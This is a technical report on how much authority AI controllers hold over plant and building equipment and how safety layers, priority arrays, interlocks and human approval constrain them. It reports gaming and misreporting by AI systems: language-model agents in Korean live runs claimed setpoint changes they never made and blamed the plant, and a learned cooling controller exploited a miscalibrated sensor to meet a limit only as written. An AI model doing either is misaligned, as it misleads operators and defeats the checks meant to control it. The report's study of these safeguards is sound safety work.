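Emergency access is a special case of authority, the defined right of a person or program to issue a given command to given equipment. On an ordinary day nobody needs the emergency key, but a plant still has to decide who may command what. "The AI runs the ventilation" leaves too much open, such as whether the AI may stop a fan or only slow it, and whether it may start one while a technician is working on the motor. A table can settle these points. This is an invented example for a small hospital:

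| Who | Command | Equipment | Range | Time limit | Operating mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI controller | Set the airflow target | Office air handler | 60–100% of design airflow | 30 minutes unless renewed | Normal |
| AI controller | None, readings only | Isolation-room fans | – | – | All |
| Duty operator | Set the fan speed | All air handlers | 30–100% | End of the shift | Normal |
| Technician | Start and stop | The unit under repair | On or off | Length of the repair | Maintenance |
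| Frost protection (fixed logic) | Stop the fan, open the heating valve | Office air handler | Full | Until the coil is warm | All |

If the AI's software crashes, its last command expires when the time limit runs out. The mode column removes the AI's authority while a technician is working inside the fan, but the technician should still lock off the power because software has bugs.

Limiting each device to its own range can still allow a dangerous combination. Suppose the hospital let the AI set the isolation room's supply fan between 300 and 400 m³/h and its exhaust fan between 375 and 500. Air flows in from the corridor when both fans are at the top of their ranges or both are at the bottom. But a supply of 400 with an exhaust of 375, which reversed the flow in the earlier example, is also within both ranges. It is safer to let the AI command only the supply and have a local controller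 keep the exhaust a fixed amount above it.

People's authority can have limits too. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) models a community centre where the heating drops to its night setting at 20:00 although elderly visitors stay until 22:00. The proposed method lets staff declare the building occupied, which sets a minimum temperature but doesn't give them control of the whole heating system. On a simulated cold day, this removed both hours of discomfort and used 77 kWh more energy, about 1% of the building's total.

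### Who may change the rules

A 60% airflow limit offers little protection if the AI can change it. In *Defining AI-Native Systems*, which is about computer systems, Tan (2026) distinguishes between executing a decision and having "revision authority", the right to change how the system decides. A trained model that picks the fan speed every five minutes may have no revision authority if people train, install and maintain it. Another model may never pick a fan speed but have far more influence over the fan because it rewrites the program that does.

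Under Tan's definition of an "AI-native" system, an AI may rewrite the system's code, but only with a verification procedure and a tested fallback, and people decide the system's purpose and what counts as correct behaviour. For equipment, this suggests adding a row to the authority table for who may change the table itself. The AI shouldn't appear in that row. It should also have no write access to the software that enforces the table, or it could change the limits indirectly.

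### A ladder from reading to acting

Bilal and colleagues give a formal version of the steps between watching and acting, written for language-model agents in network operations. In simplified notation, an agent's authority at rung $k$ has three parts:

$$A_k = (R_k,\ W_k,\ G_k)$$

Here $R_k$ is the set of tools that only fetch information, $W_k$ is the set of write tools, which can lead to a change, and $G_k$ is the set of mandatory gates, which are checks that a command must pass and that the agent can't bypass. Some write tools draft a change, and others carry it out.

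| Rung | What the agent may do | Examples of gates |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Search, summarise, suggest queries | Citing sources, limits on the number of requests |
| Analyst | Also run diagnostic tools and report likely causes | Rules for when to stop and call a person |
| Planner–executor | Also draft changes and carry out those on an approved list | Policy checks, approvals, staged rollout |
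| Closed loop | Act continuously within a narrow range | Constant monitoring, automatic rollback, regular audits |

In this report's terms, the copilot and the analyst work in advisory mode. A planner–executor is approval-gated if one of its gates requires a person's approval.

The most important part of this definition is that a gate is mandatory. A gateway that blocks any command without a valid approval is a gate, but an instruction telling a language model to ask before acting is not, because the model may fail to follow it. The next two sections cover how such checks compute their limits and whether human approval works.

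Telecom operators use a different scale. 3GPP's *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels*, from the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, scores five tasks according to whether people (P), the system (S) or both do them:

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | P | P | P | P |
| 1 | P+S | P+S | P | P | P |
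| 2 | S | P+S | P+S | P | P |
| 3 | S | S | P+S | P+S | P |
| 4 | S | S | S | S | P+S |
| 5 | S | S | S | S | S |

Awareness means noticing what is happening, and intent means setting the goal.

On the 3GPP scale, the system takes over execution completely at Level 2, while people still make every decision, so a script that applies a change an engineer has chosen would qualify. On the scale for language-model agents, the system takes over execution last, because the same software would also be choosing the change. Readers can therefore infer little about an AI's authority from a claim that a network has "automated execution". 3GPP also states that a decision reviewed by a person has the highest authority at every level, including Level 5.

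Both ladders assign a system a single level, but a plant can give one agent different levels for different equipment. In the hospital table, the AI controls the office air handler in closed loop but can only read data from the isolation room.

### Rival commands in a building

Several people and programs often send commands to the same fan. In many buildings, the BACnet protocol, a standard for exchanging readings and commands between equipment from different makers, determines which command takes effect. Each commandable value, such as the fan's speed, has a priority array of 16 slots. A command goes into the slot for its priority, and the equipment follows the filled slot with the lowest number. If every slot is empty, it uses a preset default, as OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* explains.

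Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* lists the names of the levels, most of which are simply "Available". Beckhoff's *Priority controller*, written for the company's industrial controllers, gives an example of how to use five of them:

| Level | Name | Example use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manual Life Safety | Emergency shutdown |
| 2 | Automatic Life Safety | |
| 5 | Critical Equipment Control | Frost protection |
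| 6 | Minimum On/Off | |
| 7 | Available | Operation at the control cabinet |
| 8 | Manual Operator | Operator at the management system |
| 15 | Available | The controller's own program |

An operator commanding at level 8 overrides the building's ordinary program but not its frost protection. A person can override fixed protective logic only by commanding at a higher-priority level, and level 1 is for emergencies. Under 3GPP's rule, by contrast, people always come first.

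With this allocation, an AI belongs at a level from 9 to 14, where it can adjust what the ordinary program does and an operator can still take over. Level 6 keeps a machine on or off for a minimum time after it switches, which protects compressors from frequent starts. An AI at level 10 can't cut that time short, but one at level 5 can.

Suppose the ordinary program asks for a fan speed of 60%, the AI wants 40%, and an operator who notices stale air wants 80%:

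| Situation | Level 5 | Level 8 | Level 10 | Level 15 | Fan runs at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at level 10 | – | – | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Operator takes over | – | 80 | 40 | 60 | 80% |
| AI at level 5 by mistake, operator tries to take over | 40 | 80 | – | 60 | 40% |
| AI at level 8 by mistake, writing after the operator | – | 40 | – | 60 | 40% |

In the third row, the AI's command overrides the operator's, which stays in its slot but has no effect on the fan. Clearing the AI's slot requires access to level 5, and in Siemens' system users can command or release only the levels their privileges cover. An operator with access only to level 8 would have to get help from someone else or go to the fan and switch it off.

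The fourth row is worse in one respect, because the AI's command has replaced the operator's. Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* explains that when two devices write at the same priority, the later command replaces the earlier one, and the first device to release the slot clears it for both. If the AI later releases level 8, the fan returns to the program's 60%, because the operator's 80% is no longer in the array.

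A confirmation message doesn't show whether a command has taken effect. In *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure*, Verush (2026) describes writing a value of 50 at priority level 8 to a lighting command on a training rack in Switzerland in April 2026. The tool replied that the property was updated. But the object had reported a value of 100 held at level 2, which overrides level 8, so the new command would have had no effect on the light. Level 2 is meant for automatic life safety, and Verush doesn't explain why a lamp on a training rack was using it.

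A forgotten operator command can mask an AI's commands in the same way. The AI keeps sending a fan speed of 40% and receiving confirmations, but the room doesn't respond. If it retrains on these records, it may learn that fan speed doesn't affect the air. To avoid this, the software should read back the value and priority in force after each command, and exclude masked periods from its training data.

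### Commands that nobody releases

A command stays in its slot until something clears or overwrites it. Switching off the AI in the first row doesn't clear level 10, so the fan would stay at 40% and the ordinary program would have no effect on it. The shutdown procedure has to clear the slot, and because a crashed program can't do that, another controller needs permission to clear it.

According to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a program clears a slot by writing NULL, a "no value" marker, at that slot's priority. *Quiver* (2016), an account of control experiments in a university building, describes the release as writing "0". On a system that treats 0 as an ordinary number, writing 0 at level 8 would instead tell the fan to stop, and would keep overriding the ordinary program.

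The building's facilities staff gave the *Quiver* researchers one fixed priority level and required them to release it after each experiment. An AI supplier could reasonably get the same terms. The level should be an explicit setting, since Beckhoff notes that a command sent without a priority goes to level 16, where almost any other command will override it.

The priority array only ranks commands. It doesn't limit their range, give them an expiry time or verify who sent them. Verush's test used a general-purpose command-line tool. Siemens' user privileges help only if every command goes through the management system. The other columns of the authority table therefore need separate enforcement.

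In a field trial at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, described in *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024), a remote server ran model predictive control and sent temperature and fan-speed setpoints to rooftop units. A watchdog program screened each setpoint before the unit's own controller received it. The researchers had to spend time building trust with the building's operators before they got access to its secure systems.

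### Google's cooling system

Google's data-centre cooling system is the best-known case of an AI moving from recommending actions to controlling equipment directly. The recommendation system dates to 2016, and Google announced direct control in August 2018 (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). The operators had asked whether the system's recommendations could be carried out without manual work.

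Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Before a command takes effect, the AI estimates its uncertainty and discards actions it has low confidence in. The AI system and the data centre's local controls then separately check the remaining actions. Two other safeguards run continuously, one monitoring for violations of the safety limits and the other maintaining communication between the cloud software and the site.

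The other four concern leaving AI control. The system switches automatically to a neutral state if it violates a limit, makes the transfer smoothly so that the equipment doesn't change abruptly, and keeps the site's ordinary rules ready as a backup. Human commands always override the AI's. Operators also set the limits, so in Tan's terms they kept revision authority over the boundaries after they stopped carrying out individual actions.

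Google reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% when direct control began to about 30% nine months later. The improvement is measured in energy used per unit of cooling, so the saving applies only to cooling, not to the data centre's whole electricity bill. The baseline is the site's past performance, without a parallel comparison. Google had kept the AI within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

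A later trial had a better comparison. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a similar system with the equipment maker Trane on a university campus and in a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and a rule-based controller that Trane had tuned beforehand ran the cooling plant on alternate days. The plant used about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. These smaller savings don't show that Google's 30% is wrong, because the sites, weather and baseline differ, but they are probably a safer guide to what an ordinary large building could expect.

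The building system could switch between its own rules and the AI's commands. It also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before passing it to the equipment. The AI could choose 12 settings, including which machines to run. There were 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting conditions, such as temperatures.

Writing down those limits was hard. Facility managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of rules left the AI with no permitted action, and the team had to go back to the managers to find out which rules they needed. One decision, the order in which the chillers start and stop, stayed outside the AI's authority because it can change only every few weeks, which was too different a timescale.

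The system retrained every day on data up to that day, which changed how it chose settings without human approval, although it couldn't change the limits. A plant that approves one version of a model should know whether that version will still be running a week later.

### The Fadhili gas plant

Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced in October 2025 that its AI agents were controlling the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such units wash the gas with an amine solution, which absorbs the acid gases, and then use steam to clean the solution for reuse. Too little amine or steam leaves acid gas in the product, and too much wastes energy.

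The agents use reinforcement learning and, according to Yokogawa, control the process directly. The company first trained and tested them on a simulator of the plant, then introduced them in three phases until they controlled the core process. It also connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports that the safety and interlock functions stayed intact. If so, the interlocks can still stop the process whatever the agents command.

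Yokogawa reports that the plant uses 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and that operators intervene by hand much less often. These are early figures from an evaluation that was still under way, and the company's announcement doesn't include the baseline or the measurement period. Fewer interventions could also mean that operators are checking less closely.

Neither account gives the ranges the agents may act within or says when an operator takes over. Fadhili is therefore good evidence that a large gas plant has let AI control a core process, but there is little evidence of how tightly the plant limits that control.

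### How much control AI holds in 2026

Fadhili and Google's data centres show that specially trained controllers can have real authority over large equipment. Most agents built on language models have much less. Among the works they reviewed, Bilal and colleagues identified 13 complete systems for network and IT operations. One was a read-only copilot, seven were analysts and five could make limited changes. Four of those five had been evaluated only in controlled settings such as testbeds. None of the 13 had demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent checks, or tested the whole chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. Companies don't publish everything they run, so the actual number of agents with write access is probably higher.

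Telecom networks have gone further, though in narrow areas. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* reports that the industry association TM Forum, which also uses a scale from 0 to 5, places most operators between Levels 2 and 3. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 Level 4 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, while only 21% of surveyed operators put themselves at Level 3 or above overall. Both figures can be true because a validation covers one task in one part of a network.

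Australia's NBN Co earned one of these validations for handling a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades its fixed wireless service. Ericsson, its supplier, says the system predicts the degradation, finds the cause and carries out a fix without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". That claim covers only routine cases and leaves unusual ones to people. A research firm that tracks 50 operators found none that had removed human review of exceptions.

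TechTarget describes agents in factories and plants that mostly coordinate work, for example by checking data, recommending repairs and assigning technicians, and says that few are in production use. Suppliers are starting to offer agents that can do more. In October 2026, Chemical Processing reported that Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise were developing agents that would "recommend or initiate corrective actions" in industrial plants while staff kept control of critical decisions. The announcement doesn't define "critical", and a buyer would need to know whether slowing a pump counts.

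A system described as autonomous may have no authority to command the equipment. Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Office-in-the-Loop*, tested a language-model system in a 322 m² office in Yokohama and reported energy savings of up to 48%. They write that the AI autonomously determines the heating and cooling settings, but it sent its temperature targets to the people in the office, who could then apply them at the thermostats. The system ran in advisory mode, so the savings depended on people following its advice.

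Buildings also limit what an AI could control. *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (Jung, 2026) separates controls that set a target or a mode from those that drive a device directly, and counts a system as controllable only if the building's data model includes such a control. Even getting information from a building is often difficult. Across 37 real buildings, the median building's data could answer only 16% of a standard set of operational questions. In a simulated office with better data, the AI answered nearly every question that the data allowed, so a more capable model could have answered few more. Many buildings would need more sensors, or better records of the ones they have, before an AI could safely command anything in them.

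## Safety limits that do not depend on the model

An authority table like the hospital's has no effect until software or wiring enforces it. A safety layer, which sits outside the AI model, does this by checking every command before it reaches the equipment. In Google's data centres, for example, local controls rechecked the AI's actions. The simplest layers use almost no information about the process, so few faults can affect them, but they let some harmful commands through. More elaborate layers block harmful commands more precisely and leave the AI more freedom, but more things have to be right for them to work.

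### Ranges and rate limits

A range limit sets the lowest and highest values a command may take, such as 60 to 100% airflow. A rate limit sets how much the command may change in one step.

Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, describe a current design for hotels. Every five minutes, a learned controller chooses how far to open the chilled-water valve of each cooling unit. Fixed code lets the valve move by at most 10 percentage points per step. If $a_t$ is the position the controller requests and $\bar{a}_{t-1}$ is the last position the layer sent, the new position is

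$$\bar{a}_t = \text{clip}\big(\bar{a}_{t-1} + \text{clip}(a_t - \bar{a}_{t-1},\ -10,\ 10),\ 0,\ 100\big)$$

where clip cuts a value off at the two bounds that follow it. If the valve is at 30% and the controller asks for 90%, the valve goes to 40%. It needs six steps, or half an hour, to reach 90%. If the request came from one bad reading, the valve moves 10 points and can return at the next step.

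The limit must be measured from the last position sent to the valve, not from the last request. Otherwise, if the controller requested 90% twice, the layer would cut the first request to 40%, but the second would match the first and pass, and the valve would jump from 40% to 90%. Ali and colleagues measure from the last executed command, whoever issued it, so the limit still works after an operator has moved the valve.

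None of this code learns, so a badly trained controller can't loosen the limits. There is still little evidence, though. Since 19 September 2026 the controller has run on 104 units in shadow mode, logging its commands without carrying them out.

Ranges and rate limits don't use sensor readings, so a drifting sensor can't disable them. But they assume that the equipment follows its commands. If a valve sticks at 30% while the layer's recorded position climbs to 60%, the valve will jump 30 points when it comes free. Rate limits also slow good commands. A valve limited to 10 points every five minutes takes 50 minutes to open fully, which is too long in an emergency. Protective logic therefore has to bypass the rate limit, or the limit has to allow faster movement towards the safe state.

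### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

An interlock can be as simple as a pressure switch that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the pressure is too high, whether an AI, an operator or a broken valve raised it. The switch needs no process model while it runs, but engineers use one beforehand to work out how fast the pressure can rise and how long the fuel valve takes to close. They set the trip point from those figures.

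If an interlock uses the same sensor as the controller, a fault in that sensor affects both. In the kiln, an interlock on the drifted humidity sensor would also read 60%. A safety instrumented system avoids this by using separate sensors. It still needs a safe state that a simple action can reach, and its shut-off valve must work on the rare occasions when it is needed. Designers often use a valve that a spring closes when power fails.

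An AI can weaken this protection without altering it. Suppose a shut-off valve jams unnoticed once in 50 years on average, and the plant tests it every year. The valve is then jammed about 1% of the time. If the process needs the valve once in ten years, it will be jammed when needed about once in 1,000 years. If an AI saves energy by running close to the trip point, so that the process needs the valve once a year, this failure will happen about once in 140 years. The AI's permitted range should therefore end well short of the trip point. A change that makes trips more frequent also undermines the assumptions behind the system's certification.

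Trips halt production, and a false reading can set them off, as the stop cascade in the Korean dry-air plant suggests.

### The Simplex design

The Simplex design pairs a capable AI controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple controller that engineers trust. If the AI brings the process too close to a limit, the system switches to the simple controller and the process keeps running. The switch must happen while the simple controller can still keep the process safe, so the switching boundary must be some distance inside the limit.

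Suppose a server room must stay below 27 °C, and with the cooling off it warms by at most 0.3 °C a minute. The switch checks the temperature every five minutes. The trusted controller runs the cooling at full power, which takes two minutes to have an effect. If the AI stays in control after one check, the room can warm by 1.5 °C before the next and by another 0.6 °C before the cooling works. The switch must hand over control whenever it measures more than 24.9 °C. Checking every minute would raise this threshold to 26.1 °C and give the AI more room to save energy. If the sensor might read 0.5 °C low, both thresholds drop by 0.5 °C.

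This design needs a worst-case warming rate rather than a full model of the room, and the rate is much easier to establish. It also needs a trustworthy reading at every check and working cooling equipment, since switching controllers does not help if the chiller has failed.

The commercial cooling system that Luo and colleagues tested had a weaker safeguard. The building's ordinary rules took over if the AI exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action, and a person then had to switch the AI back on. Handing over control only after a limit is exceeded can shorten the violation but can't prevent it.

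### Safety filters

A safety filter leaves the AI in control and changes only the commands that would approach a limit too quickly. Let $h$ be the margin to the limit, which in the server room is 27 °C minus the current temperature. The filter lets the margin shrink by at most a fixed fraction $\gamma$ per step:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t$$

At 25 °C the margin is 2 °C. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the next margin must be at least 1.6 °C, so the next temperature may not exceed 25.4 °C, and the one after that may not exceed 25.72 °C. The permitted steps get smaller as the limit approaches, and after ten steps of the largest permitted size the room is at about 26.8 °C. Control engineers call a margin used in this way a control barrier function.

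To apply the rule, the filter has to predict the effect of each command. Suppose the servers warm the room by 1.5 °C per step and cooling at full power removes 2.5 °C. With the cooling at a fraction $u$ of full power,

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + 1.5 - 2.5\,u$$

If the AI outputs a command for 30% cooling at 25 °C, the filter predicts 25.75 °C, which is too warm, so it sends 44% instead, the nearest value that meets the rule. A 60% command passes unchanged. With many fans and valves, the filter finds the nearest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes this method for data-centre cooling, with a thermodynamic model making the predictions while the AI learns.

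The guarantee depends on an accurate prediction. Suppose the servers warm the room by 2 °C per step instead of the predicted 1.5 °C, and the AI always requests less cooling than the filter allows. Each step then ends 0.5 °C warmer than predicted. The room keeps warming until the cooling that the filter requires offsets this error, which happens when $0.2\,h = -0.5$. The margin is then −2.5 °C, and the room settles at 29.5 °C. In general, the overshoot is the error divided by $\gamma$, so a smaller $\gamma$, which looks more cautious, increases the overshoot from a constant error. Designers can avoid this by adding the largest plausible error to every prediction.

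Sometimes no command satisfies the rule. If the servers warm the room by 3 °C per step, the temperature rises by 0.5 °C even at full cooling, but at 25 °C the filter allows a rise of only 0.4 °C. The filter then needs a different response, such as shutting down some servers.

| Protection | Process model | Sensors | Actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges and rate limits | None while running, though choosing the numbers takes knowledge of the process | None | Follow the commands they receive |
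| Interlock or safety instrumented system | Used in design, to set the trip point | Correct near the trip point, ideally separate from the controller's | A shut-off device that works when needed |
| Simplex | A worst-case rate of change, and proof that the trusted controller can recover | Correct within a known error at every check | Strong enough for the trusted controller to recover |
| Safety filter | A prediction for every command, with a known error | Every quantity the prediction uses | Respond as predicted, with some permitted command always available |

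All four also depend on the AI having no other way to reach the equipment. A rate limit on the building's control software won't help if the AI can also write directly to the fan.

### Fourteen live runs in Korea

Language-model agents have mostly lacked even simple safeguards. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a September review, found no constraint-enforcing wrappers, hard-coded fallback controllers or independent sensor watchdogs in current prototypes. The live runs that Joo and Kim reported in October are an exception.

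The agents could change setpoints on the dry-air plant only through a fixed safety layer, with the same code in every run. For each command, it checked in order:

1. whether the run allowed changes to that setpoint
2. whether the value was within the permitted range
3. whether a person had recently sent a command to the plant
4. whether the change respected absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time between changes

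If a command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and recorded it. It recorded refusals too.

In each run, the agent could change only one setpoint. In eight runs, it had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the test chamber by setting the humidity between 3 and 7%. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C by setting the supply-air temperature between 15 and 21 °C. The researchers told the agents the goal, but the agents had to find out from refusals which setpoint they could change and what its limits were. The large open-weight model GLM-5.2 did both tasks, and the closed model gpt-5.6-sol did some of the dew-point runs.

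Across the 14 runs, 61 commands reached the layer and it blocked 25. Fifteen of those were for a forbidden setpoint: the chilled water 11 times, the drying rotor three times and a fan once. Nine would have exceeded the cumulative limit, and one would have exceeded the maximum step. Setpoints changed only through the layer, and every run ended with the original setpoint restored.

The agents reached the target band in 12 runs, including all eight dew-point runs. Both failures were temperature runs that started with an unusually warm chamber. In one, the agent sent no command for three hours. The other stopped after 41 minutes because the agent kept requesting changes beyond the cumulative limit and received five refusals in a row.

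The layer refused 41% of the commands, but many of those were sensible guesses. The plant's documentation advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, and nobody had told the agents that the chilled water was off limits. The experiment therefore shows that the layer held the agents to their assigned setpoint, not that it prevented 25 accidents. It also tested only part of the layer. The range check, the hourly limit and the waiting time produced no refusals, and the check for recent human commands was never triggered because no person sent a command during the runs.

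More worryingly, agents in at least four runs reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent sent nothing for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and gave values it had supposedly read back for four of them. Twice it saw that the setpoint hadn't moved and blamed the plant. In GLM-5.2's runs, 24 to 68% of the factual claims had no support in the evidence available to it at the time. For gpt-5.6-sol, which took readings from the plant in every turn, the share was 4 to 19%.

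An operator who relied on those reports could have spent hours looking for a fault in a healthy valve. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log should be the record of what happened, and the experiment supports that conclusion. The layer must write the log itself, because an agent that invents a command can also invent the log entry.

### Simulating a plan before executing it

A fixed layer checks the value of a command, while a simulator can test what a whole plan would do to the plant. This matters after a fault, when the normal settings may no longer be safe. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on simulated equipment with two small language models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

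After a fault, the language model proposes a recovery plan and the commands to carry it out. A simulation runs those commands with the fault present. Ordinary code checks the result against interlocks, operating limits, the time allowed for recovery and the allowed movement of each device. If a plan fails, the model gets a description of what went wrong and tries again. If the model finds no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety system takes over.

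The first test used a mixing unit with four tanks and two pumps. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 60 of 60 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 51. The five faults account for only 50 runs per model, so the totals probably include ten runs with no fault. The scores on runs with faults would then be 50 of 50 and 41 of 50.

GPT-4o-mini never left out a device that the plan needed, but it did switch on devices that should have stayed off. When the main pump was degraded, 71 of the 184 devices it activated were wrong, because it kept starting that pump. In some runs with a sensor fault, it also chose a bypass when the normal route still worked.

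The second test was a chemical reactor that needs constant cooling. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. GPT-4o-mini did worst when a cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, solving four of ten runs. GPT-4.1-mini solved all ten, typically after about two corrections. When deposits gradually blocked the heat transfer, a successful plan reduced the feed, which lowered both the heat from the reaction and the plant's output. Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure if it ended in the fallback, even though the plant might still have been operating safely.

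Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current models, but the pattern of corrections is more useful. Feedback often fixed a mistake, but it fixed only 44% of GPT-4o-mini's degraded-pump runs that needed correcting, and none of its runs with the stuck cooling valve. Repeated checking stops a bad plan but may not produce a good one, so the separate safety system remains essential.

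The check also depends on a second model, the simulator, which can test a plan only against faults that somebody has already described. The experiment assumed that the monitoring software had identified the fault correctly. If a drifting sensor gives the simulator the wrong starting humidity, it may approve a plan that ruins the timber. The process averaged 33 to 41 seconds per run for the mixing unit, which is fast enough for tanks but far too slow for a press.

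### Learned controllers on real cooling plants

In 2022, Luo and colleagues reported two building trials of constrained learning on real cooling plants. The software could guarantee the limits on commands because it discarded any action that broke one. Limits on the resulting conditions, such as a water temperature 15 minutes ahead, were less certain because they relied on predictions from ten neural networks. The software rejected an action if the networks' average prediction plus the spread between them exceeded the limit.

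The AI then met those conditions most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did. It also exploited a badly calibrated sensor. The limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C) applied to a sensor in the shared supply pipe, which read 2 °F lower than the chillers' own sensors. The AI learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which made the shared sensor read 45 °F. This saved energy and complied with the rule as written, but if the chillers' sensors were accurate, the water was 2 °F too warm.

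*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as two live field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. In another field trial in 2024, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues ran a learned controller for more than 2,000 hours in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They trained it only on past operating data, without a simulator. The cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy per unit of server energy than under their ordinary controllers, and the rooms stayed within their temperature limits throughout.

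That figure covers only the cooling units in the rooms. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the cold-water valves a little further, which may have moved some of the work to the chillers elsewhere in the building.

The temperature limit in this system was part of the training reward. The penalty for each sensor was $\ln(1 + e^{T-\rho})$, where $\rho$ is the threshold. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.31 at one degree below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 1.31 at one degree above. Because it rises smoothly through the limit, a controller can get a higher total reward by breaking the limit if that saves enough energy. On a small test installation with a stricter limit of 22 °C, Zhan and colleagues' controller stayed within the limit, while two rival learning methods used less energy but broke it.

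In the production rooms, the operator set a limit that didn't depend on the reward. It let the AI control only four of the 11 cooling units in a room at first, then six, then all of them. While the AI controlled four units, a bad policy could have misdirected only about a third of the equipment.

Correcting a controller's unsafe commands before they are sent seems to protect better than only penalizing them in the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a method that first imitated an existing controller and then corrected unsafe actions before sending them. It had far fewer temperature violations than a method that relied on the reward and still saved substantial power. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the company trained its cooling controller in a simulator because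 a policy that learned online might overheat the equipment. This removes the danger from early training but doesn't limit what the finished controller can do.

### What limits miss

A layer that judges commands one at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. For example, ten permitted moves of 10 percentage points each will close a fully open valve. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) reports a subtler case in a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling. A language model set purity targets every five minutes, and before accepting each one, a gate simulated the next 30 minutes and checked nine limits.

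After some disturbances, the model began using the column's drifted state as its new target. Each early proposal was stable for 30 minutes and passed all nine checks. The harm came from repetition, because each new target was slightly worse than the last. Without the gate, this happened in six of ten runs under one set of conditions, and in one run a component that should have made up 1% of the liquid leaving the bottom made up 69% of it.

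The gate stopped the drift once a simulated path crossed a limit, and it cut the accumulated error in the worst cases by a factor of about 15. But it couldn't return the column to the proper target. It replaced each blocked target with the last one it had accepted, which had already drifted. When the model finally output the proper target, the gate blocked that too, because the jump was too large for the column to follow safely. Adding one line to the model's instructions prevented the drift in all ten runs.

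A limit on total change from a fixed starting point catches this kind of drift, and the Korean layer had one. The limit also made the task harder. The chamber warmed by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree of increase in supply-air temperature, so a cumulative limit of 3 °C allowed a rise of about 0.5 °C when the task asked for 0.6 °C. The task was still possible because the target band started at 0.3 °C, but there was little margin. Other harmful sequences need their own limits that take past commands into account. For example, Luo and colleagues did not let chillers switch on and off more than once every two hours, a rule that cannot be enforced by checking each command in isolation.

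Limits can also be wrong from the start. In Rosenthal's column, the product specification was a purity of 99%, and the gate treated anything above 99% as a violation. Normal control overshoots the target by a few hundredths of a percentage point, so 534 of the gate's 590 interventions occurred during healthy operation. In 221 cases, it blocked the correct target and replaced it with the same target. With a low feed rate and a richer mixture, all 50 runs ended at the first step because the gate rejected the specification itself and had no earlier target to fall back on.

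The gate also replaced 318 poor proposals with better ones, and most of those corrections came by accident from the misplaced limit. Counting only useful interventions would have made the limit look successful.

Luo and colleagues had similar trouble with real equipment. Some limits were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too, and others were in different units from the sensors they applied to. A unit mismatch can go unnoticed. If an engineer enters a maximum of 45, meaning °F, but the sensor reports in °C, the check allows water up to 45 °C and never blocks anything.

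Checking the limits against months of past records would show which ones block normal operation, but not which ones are too loose, because normal operation rarely reaches them. To find loose limits, engineers have to deliberately send forbidden commands, first in a simulator and then to the real safety layer with the equipment disconnected, and confirm that each one is refused.

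## Human approval and its time limits

Safety checks compare a command with limits set in advance. A person reviewing the command can also use knowledge that the system lacks, such as that the oven holds an unusually delicate product today. But the review takes time, and the process keeps running during it.

### The time budget

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe human control as the capacity to make informed choices soon enough to influence what an AI system does. In a plant, approval comes soon enough only if

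$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{response}} \le W$$

where $W$ is the warning time, $t_{\text{check}}$ covers both checking and deciding, and $t_{\text{response}}$ is the time the process takes to react to the command.

Honeywell, a maker of industrial control systems, has published a figure for $W$. Its control-room assistant, which works in advisory mode, predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, according to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026). Some warnings were presumably shorter than the average, leaving the least time for approval.

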